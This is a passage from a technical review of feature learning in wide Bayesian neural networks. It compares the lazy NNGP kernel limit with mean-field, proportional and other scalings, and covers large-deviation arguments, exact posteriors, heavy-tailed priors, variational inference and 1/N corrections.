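# Can wide Bayesian neural networks learn features? The lazy and feature-learning regimes compared

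## Bayesian neural networks, width, and what counts as learning a feature

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. The distribution starts as a prior, usually independent Gaussians, and Bayes' rule uses the training examples to turn it into a posterior. The network's predictions are averages over the posterior. Its width is the number of neurons in a hidden layer. Theorists often study the infinite-width limit because sums over very many neurons obey simple statistical laws.

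In the oldest of these infinite-width limits, the hidden layers keep the statistics they had under the prior, whatever the labels, and the network becomes a kernel machine. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, describe such a machine as embedding the data in a feature space fixed in advance and then doing linear regression there. That is an awkward model of deep learning, whose success many people credit to hidden layers that find useful features by themselves. Published answers to whether a wide Bayesian network can learn features look contradictory, in good part because researchers mean different things by "wide" and "learn features". Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025), in *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, say that the field has no consensus on the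 definition of feature learning.

### A two-layer network and its posterior

Take inputs x with d coordinates and squared length about d, and one hidden layer of N neurons. Neuron i has a vector of input weights wᵢ and a single readout weight aᵢ. The output is

f(x) = N^(−g) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x)

where φ is the activation function and g is the readout exponent. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, use the same form. Under the prior each coordinate of wᵢ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/d, which makes wᵢ·x of order one, and each aᵢ is Gaussian with variance σₐ².

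The exponent g determines how the size of prior outputs changes with width. Under the prior, the N terms in the sum have random signs, so they mostly cancel and their sum is about √N in size. The standard scaling, g = 1/2, offsets that growth, so prior outputs are of order one at every width. The mean-field scaling, g = 1, makes the output an average over neurons. Prior outputs then shrink as N^(−1/2), and the output can be of order one only if the terms reinforce each other on average instead of cancelling. Göring and colleagues warn against confusing this scaling with the mean-field approximation, a calculation in which each neuron responds only to the average effect of all the others. That approximation can be used at any value of g.

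Now add P training examples (xₘ, yₘ), and suppose that each label is the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance κ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the labels, which gives the posterior:

p(a, w | data) ∝ exp{ −(1/(2κ)) Σₘ [yₘ − f(xₘ)]² − (1/(2σₐ²)) Σᵢ aᵢ² − (d/2) Σᵢ |wᵢ|² }

The first term favours weights that fit the data, and the other two favour small weights. When κ goes to zero in a network large enough to fit all the data, only weights that fit every example keep any probability. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024) stress in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* that the prior alone determines the relative probabilities of those weights. Conventions differ between papers. Göring and colleagues, for instance, divide the squared error by P, which is equivalent to label noise whose variance grows in proportion to the size of the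 data set. A learning curve at "constant noise" therefore means something different in their work.

### A training procedure that samples the posterior

The posterior would be of mostly statistical interest if it had nothing to do with networks that people train. One kind of gradient training does sample from it. Langevin sampling is gradient descent with weight decay and added Gaussian noise:

θ ← θ − η ∇U(θ) + √(2ηκ) ξ

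U(θ) = ½ Σₘ [yₘ − f(xₘ)]² + κ { (1/(2σₐ²)) Σᵢ aᵢ² + (d/2) Σᵢ |wᵢ|² }

Here θ denotes all the weights, η is a small step size, and ξ is unit-variance noise drawn anew at each step. U is the squared error plus a weight-decay penalty. The strength of the injected noise equals the variance of the label noise, as in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025).

We can find where this process ends up by imagining many copies of the network, each with its own noise. Let p(θ) be the density of copies at θ. The gradient moves copies downhill, producing a flow of −p∇U, and the noise spreads them from crowded regions to emptier ones, producing a flow of −κ∇p. The density stops changing when the two flows cancel everywhere, so κ∇p = −p∇U, which gives p ∝ exp(−U/κ). Dividing U by κ reproduces the exponent of the posterior term by term. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*,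 derive this result from the Fokker–Planck equation, which governs how such densities evolve. The match becomes exact as the step size goes to zero and requires no assumption about width.

The posterior is thus an ensemble of trained networks. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, describe Bayesian networks as a common proxy for networks after long noisy training. "Proxy" is a fair word, because a Langevin run samples from the posterior only once it reaches equilibrium. Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, acknowledge that diffusion along the high-dimensional valley of near-zero loss could be slow for some quantities. But they cite numerical evidence that the quantities theorists usually want, such as outputs and the inputs to hidden neurons, do equilibrate.

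The problem is deeper for ordinary stochastic gradient descent, whose noise comes from the random choice of training batches. That noise is stronger in some directions than in others and depends on the current weights, so the process need not settle into a distribution of the form exp(−U/κ) (Huang and Deng, 2026, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*). Experiments with Langevin sampling therefore test the Bayesian theory directly, provided they ran long enough, while experiments with ordinary training bear on it only by analogy.

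### The hidden-layer kernel and kernel regression

For two inputs x and x′, the hidden-layer kernel is the average product of the neurons' activations:

K(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x) φ(wᵢ·x′)

The kernel's values on all pairs of training inputs form a P-by-P matrix, also written K. A large entry means the layer responds similarly to the two inputs.

Suppose for a moment that the hidden weights are frozen and only the readout weights learn. The output is then linear in Gaussian variables, so the outputs on any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian under the prior, with covariance σₐ² N^(1−2g) K. Conditioning a Gaussian on noisy observations is a textbook exercise, and the mean prediction comes out as

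f̄(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y, with λ = κ N^(2g−1) / σₐ²

where k(x) is the list of kernel values between x and the training inputs, y is the list of labels and I is the identity matrix. This is kernel regression, also known as Gaussian process regression. With a single training example it reduces to f̄(x) = y₁ K(x, x₁) / (K(x₁, x₁) + λ): the known label, carried over to the new input in proportion to similarity and shrunk a little by λ. With more examples, the inverse matrix corrects for the fact that training inputs resemble one another. The only thing about the hidden layer that enters the formula is K.

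Unfreeze the hidden weights, and the network's mean prediction is this same formula averaged over their posterior distribution. What training does to the hidden layer is then the whole issue. The reference point is the prior kernel, or NNGP kernel (for "neural network Gaussian process"), to which K converges under the prior as N grows. For the error function as activation, Ringel and colleagues give it in closed form:

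K₀(x, x′) = (2/π) arcsin{ 2c(x, x′) / √[(1 + 2c(x, x))(1 + 2c(x′, x′))] }, with c(x, x′) = x·x′/d

The kernel K₀ does not depend on the labels. A network is in the lazy regime when its posterior kernel equals K₀. It then makes the same predictions as kernel regression with K₀, and according to Helias and colleagues, only the readout weights learn.

### Four measures of feature learning

Helias and colleagues recall that "feature learning" originally referred to neurons becoming selective for the input patterns that matter to the task. For wide networks, a usable definition is a change in the hidden layers that the labels cause and that persists in the limit under consideration.

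Without the first condition, merely shrinking the weights would count as feature learning. *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024) gives an extreme example, in which a network trained on images of handwritten digits with heavy weight decay and a negligible learning rate learns almost nothing, yet its kernel departs from the initial one. Comparing posterior with prior, as Bayesian work does, avoids this problem because the prior already contains the weight decay. The second condition excludes trivial cases. Under a well-known definition from Greg Yang and colleagues, a network learns features if the covariance of its features changes by an amount that stays of order one as the width increases. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that every network of finite width meets this standard vacuously, and that the size of the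 change is what matters in practice.

That leaves open what to measure, and the literature uses at least four things.

The most common measure compares the posterior average of the kernel K with K₀. A change by an overall factor is a kernel rescaling. It leaves all relative similarities unchanged, and in the regression formula, multiplying K by a number c has the same effect on the mean prediction as dividing λ by c. A change in particular directions, such as along the label vector y, is kernel adaptation, which is closer to what most people mean by feature learning.

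Another way to measure feature learning is to look at the weights themselves. For a gradient-trained network, the usual measure is how far the weights move from their initial values. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) lists this alongside changes in the neural tangent kernel, a relative of K built from the network's gradients. A posterior has no starting point, so the Bayesian version compares the posterior distribution of the weights with the prior. For example, Corti and colleagues calculate whether the coordinates of wᵢ, which are independent under the prior, become correlated under the posterior.

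A finer way to measure feature learning is to check whether single neurons specialise, meaning that some align with a task-relevant direction while the rest stay near the prior. Göring and colleagues quantify specialisation by multiplying a neuron's readout weight by the correlation between its activation and the target function. Barbier and colleagues generate their labels with a second network, the "teacher", and measure how closely the trained neurons' weights align with the teacher's.

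Finally, the predictions may or may not differ from those of regression with K₀. Rubin and colleagues report a broader definition from the Bayesian literature, in which feature learning is a deviation from the Gaussian process prior. This definition covers a changed kernel with neurons that remain Gaussian, a switch from one Gaussian to a mixture of several, and specialised neurons.

### How the measures come apart

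A linear network shows how far two of these can disagree. Let φ(z) = z, use the mean-field scaling, and take the noise to zero. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky solve this case exactly for large N and P. With one hidden layer and one output, the posterior kernel on the training inputs is

K = K₀ + yyᵀ/u

where u is a positive number of order one. The added piece raises the similarity of any two inputs with the same label and lowers it for inputs with opposite labels, which is kernel adaptation of the plainest sort. For a new input x the kernel values change in the same pattern, with the prediction standing in for the missing label: k(x) = k₀(x) + f₀(x) y/u, where f₀(x) = k₀(x)ᵀ K₀⁻¹ y is the prediction of the prior kernel. Substituting f₀(x) gives k(x)ᵀ = k₀(x)ᵀ K₀⁻¹ K. Put that into the regression formula with λ = 0 and K cancels:

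k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y = k₀(x)ᵀ K₀⁻¹ y

The hidden layer has reorganised itself around the labels and the mean prediction has not moved at all. (The spread of predictions around that mean does shrink, so a measure based on the full predictive distribution would register a difference.)

The kernel can also fail to show whether neurons have specialised. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky give a thought experiment with two classes. In one network, each class activates a different single neuron. In another, each class activates a different half of the neurons. Both kernels are constant within a class and zero between classes, so they are proportional. They are identical if the active neurons in the first network are √(N/2) times as active as those in the second. Only the first network has specialisation in the sense of a few exceptional neurons, but a calculation that tracks only K cannot distinguish the two.

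Whether the kernel counts as changed also depends on how small changes are added up. In a network with standard scaling and P proportional to N, Corti and colleagues find a label-dependent correction to the kernel which, at zero noise, is proportional to yₘyₙ/N for the pair of examples m and n. Each entry of the correction vanishes as N grows, but all P² entries follow the same label pattern. With labels of ±1, the matrix yyᵀ/N therefore has an eigenvalue of P/N, which does not vanish. Someone who inspected only individual entries would report no feature learning, but Corti and colleagues measure the distance between the average hidden-layer responses to the two classes and find a finite shift.

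Predictions can mislead in the opposite direction. If we draw a hundred hidden neurons from the prior, freeze them, and train only the readout, the predictions will differ from those of K₀ because a hundred random neurons give a noisy estimate of it, even though the labels have had no influence on the hidden layer. Of the four measures, the change in predictions is the least informative about features on its own, though it is the one that a user of the network would care about.

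### Four ways of going to large width

A width is large only relative to something else, and the obvious candidates are the number of examples P and the input dimension d. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) observe in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* that the available infinite-width limits differ on which target functions are complex. The limits also differ on feature learning, so whether a wide Bayesian network learns features depends on the limit and on how feature learning is measured.

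Four limits recur. The last column gives a rough data set size for each, using a network with N = d = 1,000 and therefore a million hidden weights.

| Limit | Readout exponent g | Growth of P | P when N = d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | 1/2 | constant as N grows | a few dozen |
| Proportional | 1/2 | proportional to N | about a thousand |
| Mean-field scaling | 1 | constant, or proportional to N | a few dozen to a thousand |
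| Data matching weights | 1/2 | proportional to Nd | about a million |

In the classical fixed-data limit, the ratio of neurons to examples grows without bound. In the proportional limit, the ratio of examples to neurons, P/N, stays constant and is called the load. Each neuron has d weights, so for high-dimensional inputs the weights still far outnumber the examples in the proportional limit. Corti and colleagues call this regime "genuinely overparameterized" for this reason.

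The mean-field limit changes the network's output scale, so the noise must change too. At g = 1, the constant λ in the regression formula equals κN/σₐ². If κ stayed constant, λ would grow with N and, for a fixed data set and a frozen hidden layer, drive every prediction to zero. Authors therefore shrink the noise variance in proportion to 1/N. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky rescale the temperature, the physicists' name for κ. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, get the same effect by multiplying the loss by a factor proportional to N.

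The two papers treat the amount of data, P, differently. Lauditi and colleagues hold P constant, while van Meegen and Sompolinsky let it grow with N. They also reduce the prior variance σₐ² as P grows, because otherwise large readout weights would cancel the effect of the small output scale. The order of limits also matters. Lauditi and colleagues obtain their Bayesian predictor by letting noisy training reach equilibrium at finite width and then taking the width to infinity. When they remove the noise and take the width to infinity before the training time, they get a different kernel.

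Barbier and colleagues study the fourth limit, in which N is proportional to d and P to d², so the number of examples per weight stays constant. This places the network near the interpolation threshold, where the data impose about as many constraints as the network has weights. The network is wide because N is large, but it does not have many more weights than examples. Barbier and colleagues also assume that the learner knows the teacher's architecture, noise level and weight distribution, which makes the posterior mean the best possible prediction under squared error.

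An actual network has only one value each of N, P and d, which does not by itself identify the limit it belongs to. One of the networks that van Meegen and Sompolinsky sample has 500 hidden neurons, 500 examples and 510 input coordinates. Because it has as many examples as neurons and about 500 hidden weights per example, a limit with P proportional to N fits it far better than one with P proportional to Nd. One network that Lauditi and colleagues use to test their theory has 5,000 neurons and 300 examples, so treating P as constant is reasonable there. For networks between these cases, choosing a limit means guessing which ratio matters, and only a comparison with sampled networks can show whether the guess was good.

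## Why the hidden layers keep their prior kernel at infinite width

The fixed-data limit came out of an argument about overfitting. Around 1990, people often kept neural networks small, because a large network fitted by maximum likelihood would learn the noise along with the signal. The statistician Radford Neal thought Bayesians shouldn't limit network size for this reason, since few real functions are the sum of a small number of tanh units. In *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996), he let the number of hidden units go to infinity and worked out the resulting prior over functions.

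For one hidden layer, the answer follows from the central limit theorem. The output at any input is a sum of N independent terms. If each term has finite variance and the readout weights shrink as N^(−1/2), the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as N grows, so the prior over functions becomes a Gaussian process. Neal proved that this limit exists but did not give its covariance. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, calculated the covariance for certain activation functions, including the arcsine kernel K₀ given earlier for the error function. With such a formula, one can compute an infinite network's predictions in time that grows as P³.

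About two decades later, in 2018, two groups, Jaehoon Lee and colleagues and Alexander Matthews and colleagues, extended the argument to networks with several hidden layers. Others soon did the same for convolutional networks, where the number of channels goes to infinity, and for attention layers, where the number of heads does.

Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, notes that under a Gaussian prior every readout weight goes to zero as the width grows, so "hidden units are individually of no importance". In this limit, the functions computed by different output units are also independent. Such a network cannot have hidden features in the everyday sense of units that detect something important and are shared by several outputs. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) calls the same independence an "absurdly stubborn set of beliefs". It persists after learning,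 so the labels for one output have no bearing on the predictions of another.

A Gaussian prior over outputs does not by itself imply that the hidden layer stays fixed during learning, because learning moves the network to weights that were improbable under the prior. Whether the hidden layer changes depends on how improbable a changed kernel is under the prior, compared with how much better it would fit the labels.

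### The cost of moving the kernel

Take the two-layer network with standard scaling. For fixed hidden weights, its outputs on the training inputs are Gaussian with covariance σₐ²K, and the label noise adds κI. Integrating out the readout weights therefore leaves a likelihood that depends on the hidden weights only through K. Write D(K) for its negative logarithm, leaving out a constant:

D(K) = ½ yᵀ(σₐ²K + κI)⁻¹y + ½ ln det(σₐ²K + κI)

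The first term measures how badly the labels fit the similarities in K. The second penalises kernels that would fit almost any labels. *Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior* (Hron, Novak and colleagues, 2022) builds its analysis on the fact that the labels can affect the hidden weights only through the P-by-P matrix K.

Now for the prior probability of K. Let φᵢ be the list of neuron i's activations on the P training inputs. Then K is the average of N independent matrices φᵢφᵢᵀ, and by the law of large numbers it sits close to K₀. For the average to land anywhere else, a good share of the neurons must deviate in the same direction, and because they are independent the probabilities multiply. Coin tossing works the same way. The chance that a fair coin comes up heads 60% of the time falls roughly as e^(−0.02N) with the number of tosses, which is about e^(−20) after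 a thousand. For the kernel, the prior probability falls as e^(−Nγ(K)), with a rarity cost per neuron of

γ(K) = max over T of { tr(TK) − ln⟨exp(φᵀTφ)⟩ }

where T ranges over symmetric P-by-P matrices and the angle brackets average over the activations φ of a single neuron under the prior. Helias and colleagues derive this from the Gärtner–Ellis theorem, a standard result about the probability of large deviations. Two properties are easy to check. Choosing T = 0 makes the expression in braces zero, so γ is never negative. And at K = K₀, Jensen's inequality gives ln⟨exp(φᵀTφ)⟩ ≥ tr(TK₀), so no choice of T does better than zero. The prior kernel costs nothing, and every other kernel has a positive price.

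Adding the two parts gives the negative log posterior of the kernel, to leading order in N:

−ln p(K | data) ≈ N γ(K) + D(K) + constant

Both terms of D(K) are of order P, as Helias and colleagues show by expanding them in the eigenvectors of the kernel, and neither grows with N. The rarity penalty is proportional to N. If P stays fixed while N goes to infinity, the penalty therefore overwhelms the data term and the posterior concentrates at K₀, even if another kernel would fit the labels better. Near K₀ the penalty grows as N times the square of the departure, while D(K) has a roughly constant slope, so the two balance at a departure of order 1/N.

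The same formula explains why the outputs are independent. Two output units share the hidden layer, so they share K. The labels for one unit could affect the other's predictions only by changing K, and K does not change at infinite width.

### A network with one training example

The smallest possible case shows the sizes involved. Let

f = N^(−1/2) Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ

with every aᵢ and wᵢ standard normal under the prior, and condition on f = y without noise. There is one training input, so the kernel is a single number, k = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ², and its prior value is 1. The two parts of the log posterior become

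γ(k) = ½(k − 1 − ln k) and D(k) = ½(y²/k + ln k)

If y = 3, which is three prior standard deviations from zero, the data strongly favor changing k. Raising k from 1 to 1.5 lowers D by 1.3, from 4.5 to 3.2, but adds a penalty of 0.047 per neuron. The total penalty is only 0.47 with 10 neurons, so the change is worthwhile, but with 1,000 neurons it is 47, which far exceeds the reduction in D.

What remains at N = 1,000 is a tiny shift. To first order, the mean of k moves by its prior variance, 2/N, multiplied by the slope of −D at k = 1, which is (y² − 1)/2. The product is

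shift in the mean of k ≈ (y² − 1)/N

or 0.008 for y = 3. Even under the prior, k varies from one random network to the next with a standard deviation of √(2/N), about 0.045, so nobody could detect the shift in a single sampled network. Its sign depends on the label. When |y| is below 1 the kernel shrinks, because a smaller kernel makes small outputs more likely. The approximation also has limits: for 10 neurons it gives a shift of 0.8, whereas the exact posterior mean of k rises by 0.54.

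How does the network manage to output 3 with a hidden layer that has barely changed? The condition f = y forces the products aᵢwᵢ to average y/√N, which is 0.095 here instead of the prior value of zero. Each neuron's outgoing weight has become very slightly correlated with its incoming weight. No single neuron shows it, but a thousand such correlations add up to the label. Given the hidden weights, the posterior mean of aᵢ is y wᵢ/(√N k), so the readout weights lean a little towards whatever values the hidden weights happened to take. (In this linear example the two layers are interchangeable, and one could just as well describe the wᵢ as leaning towards the aᵢ. What neither layer does is change its own distribution by a noticeable amount.)

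### Deeper networks

The same argument applies to each additional hidden layer. Given the kernel of one layer, the inputs to the next layer's neurons are independent Gaussians with that kernel as their covariance, up to the weight variance. The next kernel is therefore also an average over N independent neurons, so it concentrates too. For the error function, Ringel and colleagues obtain each kernel by substituting the previous one for c in the arcsine formula. If two inputs have cosine similarity 0.5 and the second-layer weight variance is 1/N, their normalised similarity is 0.466 after one hidden layer and 0.450 after two. Calculating these numbers requires no labels, and in the fixed-data limit they remain correct after training.

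Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026) give the corresponding cost function in *Beyond NNGP*. It is built from a sum with one term per layer, which depends on that layer's kernel and the kernel of the layer below. The cost of a given final kernel is the smallest total over all choices of the kernels below it, so a change in the final kernel may be spread over several layers. The total is zero when every layer has its prior kernel. It is still multiplied by N, and the labels still enter only through the last hidden layer, so the hidden layers of a deep network also keep their prior kernels at infinite width.

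### The exact posterior over functions and over weights

*Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) proves the result for predictions with a shorter argument than the physicist's large-deviation one. The likelihood ℓ depends only on the outputs at the training inputs, and the posterior average of any quantity h is ⟨hℓ⟩/⟨ℓ⟩, where both averages run over the prior. If the prior over functions converges as the width grows, and h and ℓ are continuous and bounded, then the numerator and denominator both converge, so the posterior over functions converges to that of the Gaussian process. The proof does not need a Gaussian likelihood, so it also covers classification with a softmax output, although the limiting posterior is then not Gaussian.

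The same ratio puts a simple bound on the hidden layer. Rescale ℓ so that its largest value is 1, and let Z = ⟨ℓ⟩ be its average under the prior. For any event at all,

posterior probability ≤ prior probability / Z

For a fixed data set, Z tends to a positive number as the width N grows. Any event whose prior probability tends to zero as N grows therefore has a posterior probability that tends to zero too. This includes the event that K lies at least a fixed distance from K₀.

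An experiment by Hron and colleagues incidentally measured Z. They used rejection sampling, drawing weights from the prior and keeping each draw with probability ℓ, which gives exact posterior samples without a Markov chain that might not have converged. Their network had three hidden layers with error-function activations, and the noise variance was 0.01. At width 1,000 they kept 8,596 of two million draws, so Z was about 0.0043, and conditioning on the data could have increased any probability by a factor of at most about 230. The share of draws kept was 0.16% at width 1, 0.34% at width 10 and 0.42% at width 100, so it had nearly levelled off. At the largest width, the posterior mean and variance were indistinguishable from those of the Gaussian process and clearly different from those of the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent in wide networks. Rejection sampling is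 practical only for very small data sets, because Z shrinks rapidly as examples are added.

Hron and colleagues also proved in the 2020 paper that the posterior of any finite set of weights, excluding the output unit's bias, converges to its prior as the width grows. This can't hold for all the weights jointly, because the network would then compute a random function and ignore the labels. They warn that the result is nearly uninformative about finite networks, and the one-example network shows why. The correlation between aᵢ and wᵢ in any particular neuron fades as 1/√N, but the sum over all neurons stays equal to the label.

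The 2022 paper fixes this with a change of variables. For given hidden weights, the readout weights have a Gaussian posterior with some mean μ and covariance Σ. Hron and colleagues subtract μ from the readout weights and multiply the result by Σ^(−1/2), leaving the hidden weights unchanged. They then prove that, if the label noise is not zero, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prior and the joint distribution of the hidden weights and transformed readout weights goes to zero as the narrowest hidden layer widens. This divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they coincide. Because the transformation doesn't change the hidden weights, their joint posterior also approaches the prior. In the limit, no statistical test could distinguish the hidden layers of a network drawn from the posterior from those of a network drawn from the prior.

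Without the change of variables, the divergence between prior and posterior tends to a nonzero limit, which is the divergence between the Gaussian process before and after conditioning on the data. For one example with K₀ = 1, κ = 1 and y = 3, this limit is 2.4. All of this divergence comes from the readout weights, through their dependence on the hidden weights.

This has a practical use, since a distribution close to a standard Gaussian is easy to sample. Hron and colleagues ran a Langevin sampler in the transformed variables and obtained up to 50 times as many effectively independent samples per step. In *Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks*, Pezzetti, Favaro and Peluchetti (2024) prove that for a related family of samplers on the transformed weights, the probability of accepting a proposed move approaches 1 as the width increases, whatever the step size. These speed-ups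 do not closely track how lazy a network is. Hron and colleagues report a tenfold gain on the CIFAR-10 images for a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, which they present as well outside the Gaussian process regime. For a deeper residual network, the tenfold gain appeared only once the top layer was about as wide as the number of examples or wider; the theorem likewise compares N with P.

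### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes a fixed number of examples P, which keeps D(K) bounded while Nγ(K) grows. The balance changes if P grows in proportion to N. The argument also assumes standard scaling with constant noise, so D(K) has no factor of N. With mean-field scaling and noise variance proportional to 1/N, the misfit term also gains a factor of N, and Papagiannouli and colleagues prove that the best kernel then differs from K₀ whenever the labels are not all zero. Later sections cover both cases.

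The conclusion also depends on three assumptions that are easier to overlook. The first is that the weights are independent Gaussians with finite variance, so the kernel averages over many neurons of comparable importance. The second is that every hidden layer is wide, so every kernel concentrates. The third is that inference computes or samples the true posterior. The conclusion can fail if any of these assumptions does, even in a network of unlimited width trained on a handful of examples. Ringel and colleagues say the infinite-width limit is rarely reached in practice, though they value it as a starting point.

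### Heavy-tailed weights and shared variances

Neal has long been interested in priors under which individual hidden units remain important. In the talk he considers stable distributions, a family that includes the Gaussian. The other members, of which the Cauchy distribution is the best known, have such heavy tails that their variance is infinite. For tanh units, drawing the readout weights from a Cauchy distribution whose scale shrinks as 1/N keeps the output of order one, but the output looks very different from a Gaussian sum. At any large width, about 2/(πt) neurons are expected to have a readout weight above t in absolute value, so about six have a weight above 0.1. Under a Gaussian prior with variance 1/N, the expected number above 0.1 is 1.6 for N = 1,000 and practically zero for N = 10,000.

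Writing each Cauchy weight as a Gaussian weight with its own random variance vᵢ shows how this affects the lazy argument. Given the variances, the outputs have covariance Σᵢ vᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ. A few neurons with very large vᵢ dominate that sum, so it does not concentrate, however wide the layer is. The posterior can alter it by changing only the input weights of a few important neurons, which requires a departure from the prior that does not grow with N. Neal therefore says that networks with such priors can have "hidden features" found from the data. Yet the bound with Z still applies to the ordinary hidden-layer kernel K, which gives every neuron the same weight, so K converges to K₀ and a researcher who measured only K would call this network lazy.

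Inference is more convenient with the Gaussian limit because it takes only matrix operations, with "no actual network needed", as Neal puts it. For the other stable priors, he sees no feasible way to work with the limit directly, so one has to sample real networks.

A milder departure keeps the weights Gaussian but makes their variance random. Suppose that all the readout weights share one variance σₐ², drawn from an inverse-gamma distribution with ν degrees of freedom and scale 1. At infinite width the prior over outputs becomes a Student-t process, which is a mixture of Gaussian processes that differ only by an overall factor. Conditioning on noiseless labels then multiplies the predictive covariance of the ordinary Gaussian process by

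(ν + yᵀK₀⁻¹y)/(ν + P)

apart from a small correction for the tails. With ν = 4, 20 examples and labels for which yᵀK₀⁻¹y is 80 instead of the expected 20, the factor is 84/24 = 3.5, and the error bars widen by a factor of 1.9. Labels do influence the limit here, but only through one number. The mean prediction is unchanged, and so is the hidden layer.

Neal usually gives the weights from each input coordinate their own random variance, shared by all the neurons. He calls this automatic relevance determination. If a coordinate appears irrelevant to the labels, the posterior shrinks its variance, which shrinks the weights from that coordinate in every neuron at once. This requires one unlikely draw from the prior instead of N, so the negative log prior probability of the change has no factor of N. The hidden-layer kernel therefore responds to the labels at infinite width, with P fixed and standard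 scaling. This counts as feature learning by the definition used here, but the kernel can move only within a family the modeller chose in advance. Someone who works with Gaussian processes would call it fitting the kernel's hyperparameters.

*Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025) treats priors of this general type, in which the weights depend on one another. In the infinite-width limit, the posterior is a mixture of Gaussians over a kernel that remains random, and conditioning on the data changes the kernel's distribution.

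### A narrow layer among wide ones

The 2022 theorem requires the narrowest hidden layer to grow, and this condition matters. Suppose every layer is very wide except one, which has B neurons. The kernel of that layer is an average over B terms, so it fluctuates from one random network to the next no matter how wide the others are. The fluctuation carries through to every later layer. The penalty for changing the kernel is roughly Bγ, which the data term can match, instead of Nγ.

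The one-example calculation also applies to a network with a bottleneck, with the bottleneck width B in place of N. If all the activations are linear and there is a wide layer on each side of the bottleneck, the kernel of the last hidden layer converges to k = (1/B) Σ h_b², where the h_b are the B activations in the bottleneck, each standard normal under the prior. With a bottleneck of 10 neurons and y = 3, the posterior mean of the kernel is 1.54 instead of 1, and widening the other layers from a thousand neurons to a million does not return it to 1. A bottleneck also makes the outputs dependent, because they all depend on the same ten activations, so the labels for one output carry information about the kernel that the others use.

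With one example, the labels can only rescale the bottleneck kernel. With several, the kernel is a random matrix, and the labels can also change it in particular directions.

### Inference that ignores correlations

Most users of Bayesian networks do not sample the exact posterior. A popular alternative is variational inference, which picks the best approximation to the posterior from a manageable family of distributions. In its factorised form, the family contains only distributions in which all the weights are independent Gaussians. Statisticians call this mean-field variational inference, but it is unrelated to the mean-field scaling.

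Factorised inference fails in wide networks, as the one-example network suggests. The exact posterior fits the label through weak correlations between aᵢ and wᵢ, which a factorised distribution cannot have. It can produce a non-zero average output only by giving both weights non-zero means, and the product of those means has to average f̄/√N, where f̄ is the desired output. The smallest divergence from the prior that achieves this is √N |f̄|. For N = 1,000, κ = 1 and y = 3, the exact posterior has a mean output of 1.5 and a divergence from the prior of 1.2. Reaching the same mean output with independent weights requires a divergence of 47 and improves the expected log likelihood by only 3.4, so the best factorised distribution stays near the prior.

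Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) prove in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that a mean-field network's predictions return to those of the prior as its width N grows. The proof covers networks of any depth with odd activation functions, such as tanh or the error function. Mean-field variational inference maximises the expected log likelihood minus the divergence from the prior. The prior is one of the candidates, so the optimum must score at least as well, and they use this to show that its divergence is at most a constant that does not depend on N. They also show that, for a given divergence, the mean output is at most of order 1/√N, so it shrinks to zero as N grows. This is worse than laziness, because a lazy network can still fit its data well, whereas in the limit this one predicts zero everywhere with its prior uncertainty.

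Their experiments agree. When single-layer networks were trained on two points labelled −1 and +1, their mean prediction was within about 0.01 of the prior mean once the width passed a thousand. On two real data sets, "concrete" and "slump", the test error of tanh networks rose with width. The proven bounds are much looser than these results and too loose for the widths people normally use. They also weaken as the data set grows, because with L hidden layers the guarantee requires P^(L+1)/N to go to zero.

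The theorem does not cover activation functions that are not odd, such as ReLU. A ReLU neuron has a positive average activation under the prior, and this average depends on the input. If every readout weight shifts its mean by 1/√N, the output gains a mean of order one that is proportional to the average activation, while the total divergence is only ½. Coker and colleagues construct a data set with labels close to this curve, and factorised inference fits it even in a network about four million neurons wide. On their other data sets, the fit of ReLU networks also got worse with width, though it was not clear whether the predictions were converging to the prior. When a wide Bayesian network underfits after variational training, the cause may well be the approximation, in which case the underfitting is not evidence about what the exact posterior does to the hidden layers.

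## The first corrections in one over the width

Real networks have finite width, so their hidden layers respond to the labels at least a little. The usual way to calculate this response is perturbation theory, which starts from the lazy solution and adds corrections in powers of 1/N. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) calls this weak feature learning, because the hidden layers are treated as departing only slightly and linearly from their fixed infinite-width values.

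The posterior multiplies the prior probability of each set of hidden weights by e^(−D(K)), where D(K) is the penalty for fitting the labels with kernel K. In a wide network, K rarely differs from K₀ by more than about 1/√N, and D is nearly linear over that range. Multiplying a distribution by the exponential of a small linear function shifts the average of any quantity by its covariance with that function. The first correction therefore depends only on the slope of D at K₀ and the covariances of K under the prior.

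### A formula that covers most architectures

Zavatone-Veth, Canatar and colleagues (2021), in *Asymptotics of representation learning in finite Bayesian neural networks*, carry this out for any network with a linear readout and Gaussian label noise. The hidden layers may be fully connected, convolutional or recurrent, as long as the infinite-width limit exists. Let O be any quantity that depends only on the hidden layers, such as one entry of K. To first order,

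E_post[O] ≈ E_prior[O] + ½ Σₘₙ Sₘₙ cov_prior(O, Kₘₙ)

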